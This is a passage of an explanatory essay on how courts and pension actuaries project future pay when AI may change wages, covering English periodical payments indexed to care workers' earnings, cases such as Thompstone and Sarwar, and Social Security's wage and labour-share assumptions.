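| Investments earn less | Claimant | Defendant |
| Claimant lives longer and needs more care | Claimant | Defendant |
| Wages in general rise faster | Claimant | Defendant |
| The claimant's lost occupation does better than the index | Claimant | Claimant |
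| Pay falls in the job the claimant can still do | Claimant | Claimant |

English judges have been able to impose periodical payments since 2005, even if both parties object. The statute links the payments to the Retail Prices Index (RPI) unless the court chooses otherwise. In *Flora v Wakom (Heathrow) Ltd* (2007), the Court of Appeal treated RPI as a default that judges could replace to achieve full compensation.

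The choice of index matters most for care, because almost all of its cost is wages. Lewis, in *The Indexation of Periodical Payments of Damages in Tort*, describes Charles Beattie, who suffered severe brain damage in a car accident at 17 and later received payments linked to retail prices. Over twelve years the payments rose by 35% and the cost of his care by 60%, so they no longer paid for all the care he needed. In another of Lewis's examples, payments of £10,000 a year grow to £20,975 after 30 years if they are linked to prices rising at 2.5% a year, and to about £37,500 if they are linked to earnings rising at 4.5%.

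### Thompstone and the carers' index

In *Thompstone* (2008), the Court of Appeal heard four claims against the National Health Service (NHS) together. It held that the figures for care assistants (occupation code 6115) in the official Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings (ASHE) were a better index for carers' wages than retail prices, according to Inner Temple Library's *Thompstone v Tameside and Glossop Acute Services NHS Trust* (2008). Courts can match the payments to a level of pay within the occupation. For example, if a claimant needs skilled carers, the payments might follow the 80th percentile of care workers' hourly pay.

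Victoria Wass, the economist who also worked on the Ogden factors, proposed the criteria for choosing an index, including how closely the data match the loss, how reliable they are, and whether statisticians can keep producing them. The NHS argued that higher payments would take money from other patients, and its actuary put the extra cost of existing claims at £1.678 billion. The trial judge thought that figure much too high but accepted that the increase would be very significant. The Court of Appeal held that the effect on NHS budgets was irrelevant to calculating a claimant's financial loss.

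The index has recently risen quickly. Keoghs' *ASHE data release 2025* (2025) reports that the 80th percentile rose by 7.25% in a year, while consumer prices were rising by 3.8%. It also notes that the yearly recalculation can lower a payment. Median annual pay for all full-time employees rose by 4.35%, according to Weightmans' *Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings (ASHE) 2025 published* (2025).

An index suited to a claimant's carers can therefore be a poor measure of the claimant's own lost pay. If the two growth rates for 2025 continued for ten years, a payment of £10,000 would reach about £20,100 on the care index and £15,300 on the median. Pay in care work and in the claimant's former occupation could also diverge for reasons unconnected with the claimant. In July, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Care workers to be represented in Fair Pay Agreements* (2026) announced that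 the government is setting up a body to negotiate care workers' pay. AI might lower office pay while people still need carers to help them wash and dress. A former clerk whose payments for lost earnings followed the care index would then receive much more than clerks were earning.

### An index for lost earnings

In *Sarwar v Ali & Anor* (2007), the High Court ordered separate periodical payments for lost earnings and care. Waseem Sarwar was 17 when a car accident paralysed him. The judge found that he would probably have worked in finance, economics or accountancy until he was 68, earning an average of £55,000 a year in 2006 pay, and that he could no longer earn anything. The judge linked the payments for lost earnings to the 90th percentile of the pay of all men working full time, and the payments for care to the 90th percentile of care workers' pay.

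The judge avoided an index for finance workers because he could not tell which occupation Sarwar would have entered. Wass supported the broader measure with evidence that occupations generally keep their places in the distribution of earnings. AI could make that pattern less reliable, and the payments for lost earnings will run into the early 2050s. Sarwar would receive more than an accountant would have earned if accountants' pay fell far behind that of other well-paid men, and less if it moved ahead. A broad index is still the better choice for someone so young, who could have avoided a declining occupation.

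The warehouse worker would be harder to compensate this way because his loss is the difference between two kinds of pay. Suppose warehouse pay rose by 3% a year for ten years while desk pay stayed at $40,000. The gap between his two jobs would grow from $10,000 to about $27,200, but a $10,000 payment linked to warehouse pay would reach only $13,400. An accurate payment would need two indices:

Yearly payment = *U* × (growth in warehouse pay) − *R* × (growth in desk pay)

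Growth here means pay in that year divided by pay at the time of the award. A court would also have to decide what to do if the result is negative. Linking the payment to his actual earnings would avoid the second index, but he would then lose a dollar of compensation for every extra dollar he earned.

An index can move even when nobody's pay has changed. In *Sarwar*, the defence expert Douglas Hall calculated that if 10% more care workers joined the occupation, all on rates above the 90th percentile, that percentile would rise by 12.2%. The judge thought this unrealistic, and accepted Wass's reply that such an influx would also change what Sarwar had to pay his carers. This argument does not apply to lost earnings, because the claimant is not hiring anyone. If an occupation stopped recruiting beginners, its median pay would rise, and so would a payment linked to it.

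Occupation codes change too. In 2010 the Office for National Statistics, which publishes the survey, split care workers' code into two. It agreed to keep publishing figures for the old code, but it changed how it calculated them and could not supply a number that the standard court order required. According to the High Court's judgment in *RH (A Child) v University Hospitals Bristol NHS Foundation Trust* (2013), the NHS had 643 claims with such orders and could not calculate the payments due in December 2012 as the orders specified. The revised hourly rate for 2011 was 11 pence lower than the first published one, although earlier revisions had never exceeded 2 pence. The court approved a substitute formula. These problems arose even though care work itself had hardly changed, so an index for an occupation that AI was reorganising would probably need more adjustments.

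### What the insurer takes on

Payments linked to wages leave the insurer with a risk it cannot easily pass on. British index-linked government bonds follow prices, and no bond follows the pay of care workers. Suppose an insurer must pay £100,000 a year, rising with wages, to someone expected to live 49 more years, as Sarwar was. If its investments grow as fast as wages, it needs £4.9 million today. If wages grow about one percentage point a year faster than its investments, it needs £6.3 million. Every order linked to the same index would become more expensive at the same time, so the insurer could not reduce the risk by taking on more of them.

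AI could also lower the insurer's costs. If it reduced wages generally, payments for lost earnings would shrink, and claimants would lose income as they would have without the injury. A claimant who had already taken a lump sum would keep the full amount.

Niebuhr and Martin point out that periodical payments may keep claims on defendants' books indefinitely. They expect defendants such as the NHS to pay less at first and possibly much more in the long run. Claimants also have reasons to avoid periodical payments. At the end of his trial, Sarwar asked for a lump sum, partly because he wanted more control over his life. The judge refused after hearing that a lump sum would probably leave Sarwar unable to pay for his care.

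Most claimants never face this choice because, as Lewis notes, only about one personal injury case in 14 involves any future loss. If the parties settle, they can still agree on a lump sum, and the claimant's lawyer can use the prospect of an order to negotiate a higher amount.

### Awards that can be reopened

Courts can also deal with an uncertain future by deciding part of the claim later. English courts can award provisional damages, which assume that a particular complication will not occur and let the claimant return for more if it does. In *Sarwar*, the parties agreed to this for epilepsy and for a spinal cyst that had about a 5% chance of causing major symptoms. The power covers only serious disease or deterioration in the claimant's physical or mental condition, so the decline of an occupation would not qualify. Under the American compensation statute that covered John Rambo, the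 injured crane operator, a nominal award could rise if his earning capacity fell, which is closer to what the warehouse worker needs.

Reopening a claim over a lost job would often be difficult. Twenty years later, the parties would have to decide whether a clerk lost work because of AI, a poor employer or an old back injury. The insurer could not close its file, and the claimant might hesitate to change jobs while a claim was possible.

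A settlement could avoid some of these disputes by tying part of the payment to published figures. For example, the warehouse worker might accept $235,600 now, plus a further sum with a present value of $140,900 if official statistics showed that desk pay had fallen by 25% relative to warehouse pay by year 11. If the chance of that were 30%, the right to the further sum would be worth about $42,300. A weighted lump sum would include that $42,300 for every claimant. The conditional payment would go only to claimants who needed it, but the insurer would owe it to all of them in the same year.

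## How pension actuaries project pay

A pension actuary forecasts pay to estimate how much money a pension fund needs to cover the benefits it has promised. The forecast often reaches as far ahead as a court's, but it covers a whole group, and the actuary can revise it regularly, while a court usually forecasts one person's pay once.

Pension actuaries need to project pay because both benefits and contributions depend on it. In a defined benefit plan, the pension is based on a member's salary, either at the end of a career or averaged over it, so the fund already owes benefits whose size depends on future pay. Employers and members usually contribute a percentage of pay. AI could affect benefits and contributions differently.

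### The salary scale

The salary scale is the actuary's assumption about how members' pay will grow. The main American standard for this work, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Selection of Assumptions for Measuring Pension Obligations* (2023), divides pay growth into inflation, productivity growth and merit. Merit covers pay growth specific to the person, such as from promotion, seniority and performance.

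Suppose a 35-year-old earning $50,000 joins a plan that pays 1.5% of final salary for each year of service. The actuary assumes her pay will grow by 4% a year, made up of 2.4% for inflation, 1.1% for productivity and 0.5% for merit. Her pay reaches about $162,200 at 65, and 30 years of service give her a pension of about $73,000 a year. If her pay grows by 3% a year instead, the pension is about $54,600, a quarter less. In today's prices, the two pensions are worth about $35,800 and $26,800.

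A plan that averages her salary over her whole career is less sensitive to assumed pay growth, because her early pay counts as much as her late pay. At the same 1.5% a year, the pension would be about $42,100 with 4% growth and $35,700 with 3%, which is 15% less.

AI could affect each part of the salary scale differently. Faster productivity growth raises pay only if workers receive some of the gain. Merit increases could shrink if AI took over the work that prepares junior staff for promotion. Actuaries often estimate merit increases by comparing the pay of plan members of different ages. This method has the same problem as economists' age-earnings profiles, because today's 35-year-olds may not get the promotion opportunities that today's 55-year-olds had.

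### Slower pay growth and fewer members

Total payroll can grow at a different rate from individual members' pay because people join and leave. The standard therefore calls for a separate payroll assumption, which should be consistent with the salary scale but will usually differ from it. Actuaries can start by leaving out merit increases, since some members tend to be promoted as better-paid ones retire. They must also judge whether the number of members will rise, fall or stay the same.

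The distinction matters most for a plan that covers one occupation. Suppose 1,000 clerks have a total payroll of $50 million, and their plan is $40 million short of what it needs for benefits they and earlier members have already earned. Of those benefits, $60 million depends on the final salaries of clerks who are 15 years from retirement. The fund earns 6% a year, and contributions for new benefits exactly cover their cost. If payroll grows by 3.5% a year, the employers can make up the shortfall over 20 years by paying another 5.3% of payroll.

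The table shows what happens if pay grows one percentage point more slowly than the actuary assumed, or if employers stop replacing some retiring clerks and the membership shrinks by 3% a year. All figures are present values.

| What happens | Cost of benefits already earned | Contributions towards the shortfall | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay grows one point more slowly | $8.1 million lower | $3.2 million lower | $4.9 million better off |
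| Membership shrinks by 3% a year | No change | $8.9 million lower | $8.9 million worse off |
| Both | $8.1 million lower | $11.1 million lower | $3.0 million worse off |

Slower pay growth helps this plan because its members will retire on smaller pensions. A shrinking membership hurts it because fewer clerks remain to pay for the benefits that earlier clerks earned. To make up for the loss in the second row, the employers would have to pay 6.8% of payroll instead of 5.3%, which would make clerks more expensive to employ just as AI was becoming a substitute for them.

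A 3% yearly decline is much faster than the decline of about 0.4% that BLS projects for office and administrative work, but much slower than the decline for photographic process workers, whose jobs fell by two thirds in ten years. A plan that covers many occupations would lose less if its growing occupations replaced the lost contributions. A fund may also own shares in companies that profit from automation, which would offset some of its losses.

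### A pay-as-you-go system

Social Security, the American state pension, covers nearly every occupation and is mostly pay-as-you-go, meaning that today's workers fund today's pensioners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), the program covers about 186 million workers and pays benefits to more than 71 million people, or about 2.6 workers for each beneficiary. Its finances depend heavily on total taxed pay but little on the decline of any one occupation, since a clerk who becomes a care worker keeps contributing.

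In *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, Munnell (2026) reports that benefits now cost 15.4% of taxable payroll and that the programme's trustees expect them to cost 16.2% in 2040 as the population ages. If AI cut taxable payroll by 5% while benefits stayed the same, the cost would reach 16.2% immediately.

Slower wage growth also weakens the system's finances, but lower pensions later offset part of the loss. The formula for new pensions follows the national average wage, so people who retire after years of slow wage growth receive less. After retirement, pensions rise with prices instead. A slowdown in pay therefore reduces the system's income immediately and its costs only gradually.

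AI could also reduce payroll tax revenue without reducing total pay if it shifted more pay above the annual limit on each person's taxable earnings. The Congressional Budget Office already expects payroll taxes to fall slightly as a share of the economy over the next 30 years because high earners' pay will grow faster than other people's (CBO 2026). The trustees assume that 82.5% of covered earnings will be taxable in 2035. If AI concentrated pay among high earners and lowered that share to 80%, payroll tax revenue would be 3% lower for the same total pay.

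### The official wage assumptions

An economist who needs a long-range rate of wage growth for a court can take one from pension actuaries' projections. Social Security's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* projects that average wages will grow 1.76% a year faster than prices from 2025 to 2035, and 1.14% faster from then until 2100. For the later period, its favourable projection is 1.74% and its unfavourable one is 0.53%.

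The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) explains the long-run figure. It starts with productivity growth of 1.63% a year and makes three deductions:

- 0.35 points, because the prices of what workers buy rise faster than the prices of what the economy produces
- 0.09 points, because benefits such as health insurance take a growing part of employers' spending on staff
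- 0.05 points, because people work slightly fewer hours

A fourth adjustment, for any change in labour's share of the economy, is zero. The result is growth of about 1.15% in average real earnings, close to the figure for wages.

The actuaries assume faster growth than the 0.92% a year that average real earnings grew from 1969 to 2019. They argue that young baby boomers and large numbers of women entering the workforce held down average pay in the 1970s and 1980s, and that this will not happen again. They therefore give more weight to later periods, when growth averaged 1.03% or 1.23% a year, depending on the starting year.

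The actuaries write that there is no consensus about how much AI will raise productivity or for how long. If it does so for a time, they expect it to help lift growth from its recent slow pace to the 1.63% they already assume, so that rate includes some gains from AI. They assume no productivity growth in government and nonprofit organisations, because official statistics measure the output of these organisations by what it costs. An agency that used AI to do the same work with fewer staff would therefore appear to produce less.

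Munnell, of the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, notes that the trustees nevertheless raised their forecast of annual productivity growth for 2025 to 2035 by 0.05 percentage points, to 1.62%. The increase improved the projected finances, partly offsetting the damage from lower birth rates and immigration. She does not find the case for the change very persuasive.

CBO expects productivity to grow by only 1.3% a year from 2026 to 2036, even with an explicit allowance for AI. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026) puts that allowance at 0.1 percentage points a year. According to Fortune (2026), this would make the economy 1% larger in 2036 than it would have been without AI. In 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget projected much faster productivity growth of 2.41% for 2035.

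These differences have a large effect on projected pay. After the Social Security actuaries' deductions, CBO's earlier long-run rate of 1.32% gives real earnings growth of about 0.8% a year, while the White House figure gives 1.9%. An expert who cites "the official forecast" should therefore name the agency and check whether the opposing expert used a different one.

The trustees' figures can also supply a net discount rate. The trustees assume that government bonds will eventually yield 2.3% after inflation and that real wages will grow by 1.14% a year, which implies a net rate of about 1.15%. That rate is close to the 1% in the warehouse worker's base case and would put his loss at about $231,100. However, the trustees expect lower interest rates and faster wage growth in the near future, so a rate based on their whole forecast would be lower.

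### Labour's share of income

Of the trustees' assumptions, AI is most likely to upset the one about labour's share. They estimate that pay, benefits and self-employment income made up 58.0% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, and assume that this share will recover to 61.2% by 2035 and stay roughly constant after that. They reason that the shares of income going to workers and to owners of capital tend to be stable in the long run.

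Recent data have moved the other way. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, put workers' share of output at 54.1%, down from 55.3% a year earlier and the lowest since the government began tracking it after the Second World War. The trustees based their assumptions on data that generally ended in the third quarter of 2025.

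| Measure | Recent figure | Official projection |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and self-employment income as a share of GDP (Social Security Trustees) | 58.0% in 2025 | 61.2% by 2035 |
| Wages and salaries as a share of GDP (CBO) | 42.3% in 2025 | 42.1% in 2031–36 |
| Workers' compensation as a share of output (Scheid) | 54.1% by June 2026 | None |
| Employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 | None |

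The levels in the table differ mainly because the measures cover different things. For example, CBO's measure leaves out benefits and self-employment, while the trustees' includes both. The forecasts themselves also differ, since CBO expects almost no change and the trustees expect a recovery.

That recovery in labour's share accounts for nearly a third of the wage growth that the trustees expect over the next ten years. If labour's share stayed at 58.0% and the rest of their forecast held, real wages would grow by about 1.2% a year instead of 1.76%, and would be about 5% lower in 2035 than they forecast. If pay in both of the warehouse worker's jobs fell behind his base case in the same way, his loss would be about $10,000 smaller.

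Even the trustees' unfavourable projection has labour's share recovering to 60.5%. It includes weak wage growth, but mainly because of slow productivity growth and other factors. From 2019 to 2024, the falling share roughly halved real earnings growth, cutting it by about 0.9 points a year to about 0.9%. Restrepo's model, in which labour's share tends to zero, lies far outside the trustees' range.

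Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher share of income for capital in a set of long-term scenarios, and estimate how each scenario would affect federal debt. Similar scenarios for Social Security would show whether its finances could withstand rapid economic growth without rapid payroll growth.

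### What professional standards require

Under the American standard, actuaries for private and local government pension plans must choose assumptions that suit the purpose of the calculation, take account of relevant data, and reflect their own estimate of the future, market prices, or both. The assumptions should not be significantly optimistic or pessimistic, although actuaries may add a margin for bad outcomes if they disclose it. Actuaries can meet these conditions and still choose different assumptions.

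Several of the rules are relevant to AI. Actuaries must consider whether changed conditions have made historical data a poor guide to the future. They may use different salary scales for different groups of employees, such as clerks and engineers, and the rates may change over time. When they rely on another specialist's forecast, they should consider whether they know of significant disagreement among experts, as there certainly is about AI's effect on pay.

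Assumptions must also be consistent with each other. In the standard's example, an actuary who expects more staff to leave a declining employer may also need to change the assumptions about retirement and pay rises. This resembles the rule that an expert in court should assume the same future when projecting earnings with and without the injury.

Actuaries still have to make a forecast when the future is uncertain. Under the standard, uncertainty about future improvement in life expectancy does not by itself make it reasonable to assume no improvement. The same reasoning would apply to an actuary who assumed that AI would have no effect on pay only because nobody could measure the effect. But the standard does not require refinements that would make no material difference, so an actuary for a plan whose members are mostly retired could reasonably ignore AI's effect on pay.

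The actuary must describe each significant assumption, give the reasons for it, and explain the general effect of any change since the last valuation. According to the standard's background notes, changing an economic assumption by a quarter or half a percentage point can move the result by several percent or more. A companion standard, ASOP 51, lists sensitivity tests and scenarios among the ways to assess risk. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council's technical standards also require suitable assumptions and an explanation of the main uncertainties.

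A court expert could adopt these disclosure rules without any change in the law. An economist who had raised projected wage growth from 1% to 1.5% since a previous case would then have to disclose the change, explain it, and show its effect on the award.

### Errors that a fund can correct

American actuaries must check at each valuation whether their earlier assumptions are still reasonable, and private defined benefit schemes in the UK need a full valuation at least every three years. If members' pay has grown faster than expected, the fund can raise contributions while they are still working.

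The later the actuary finds an error in the projected pay of the 35-year-old in the final-salary plan, the more it costs each year to correct. Suppose the actuary assumes that her pay will grow by 3% a year, but it grows by 4%. Her pension will be about $18,400 a year larger than planned. If each dollar of yearly pension costs $14 at 65, the fund needs an extra $257,000 by then. With a 5% return, an extra $3,900 a year in contributions from the start would have covered this. If the actuary finds the error when the worker is 45, the extra contribution is $7,800 a year, and at 55 it is $20,400.

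Social Security has the most thorough record of such corrections, because its trustees publish a new projection every year. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) notes that the architects of the 1983 reforms assumed real wage growth of 1.5% a year, but it has averaged about 0.9% over the past 20 years. Over 20 years, that gap leaves average wages about 11% lower than assumed. According to Munnell, the projected 75-year balance went from a surplus of 0.02% of taxable payroll in 1983 to a deficit of 4.42% in 2026. Changes in economic data and assumptions account for 0.90 points of that change. More than half came from moving the 75-year period forward, which each year drops a year with a better balance and adds one with a worse balance.

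Finding an error does not raise the money to cover it, however. Congress has not closed the gap, and Munnell reports that the retirement fund will run out in 2032, after which tax revenue will cover 78% of promised benefits. A plan for one declining occupation may also be left with a shortfall if the employers who should pay more have closed or no longer employ anyone in that occupation.

The Social Security actuaries can wait for better evidence about AI because they will publish new assumptions next year. A court that uses their wage forecast to set a lump sum also adopts their decision to wait, but it cannot change the award when that evidence arrives.
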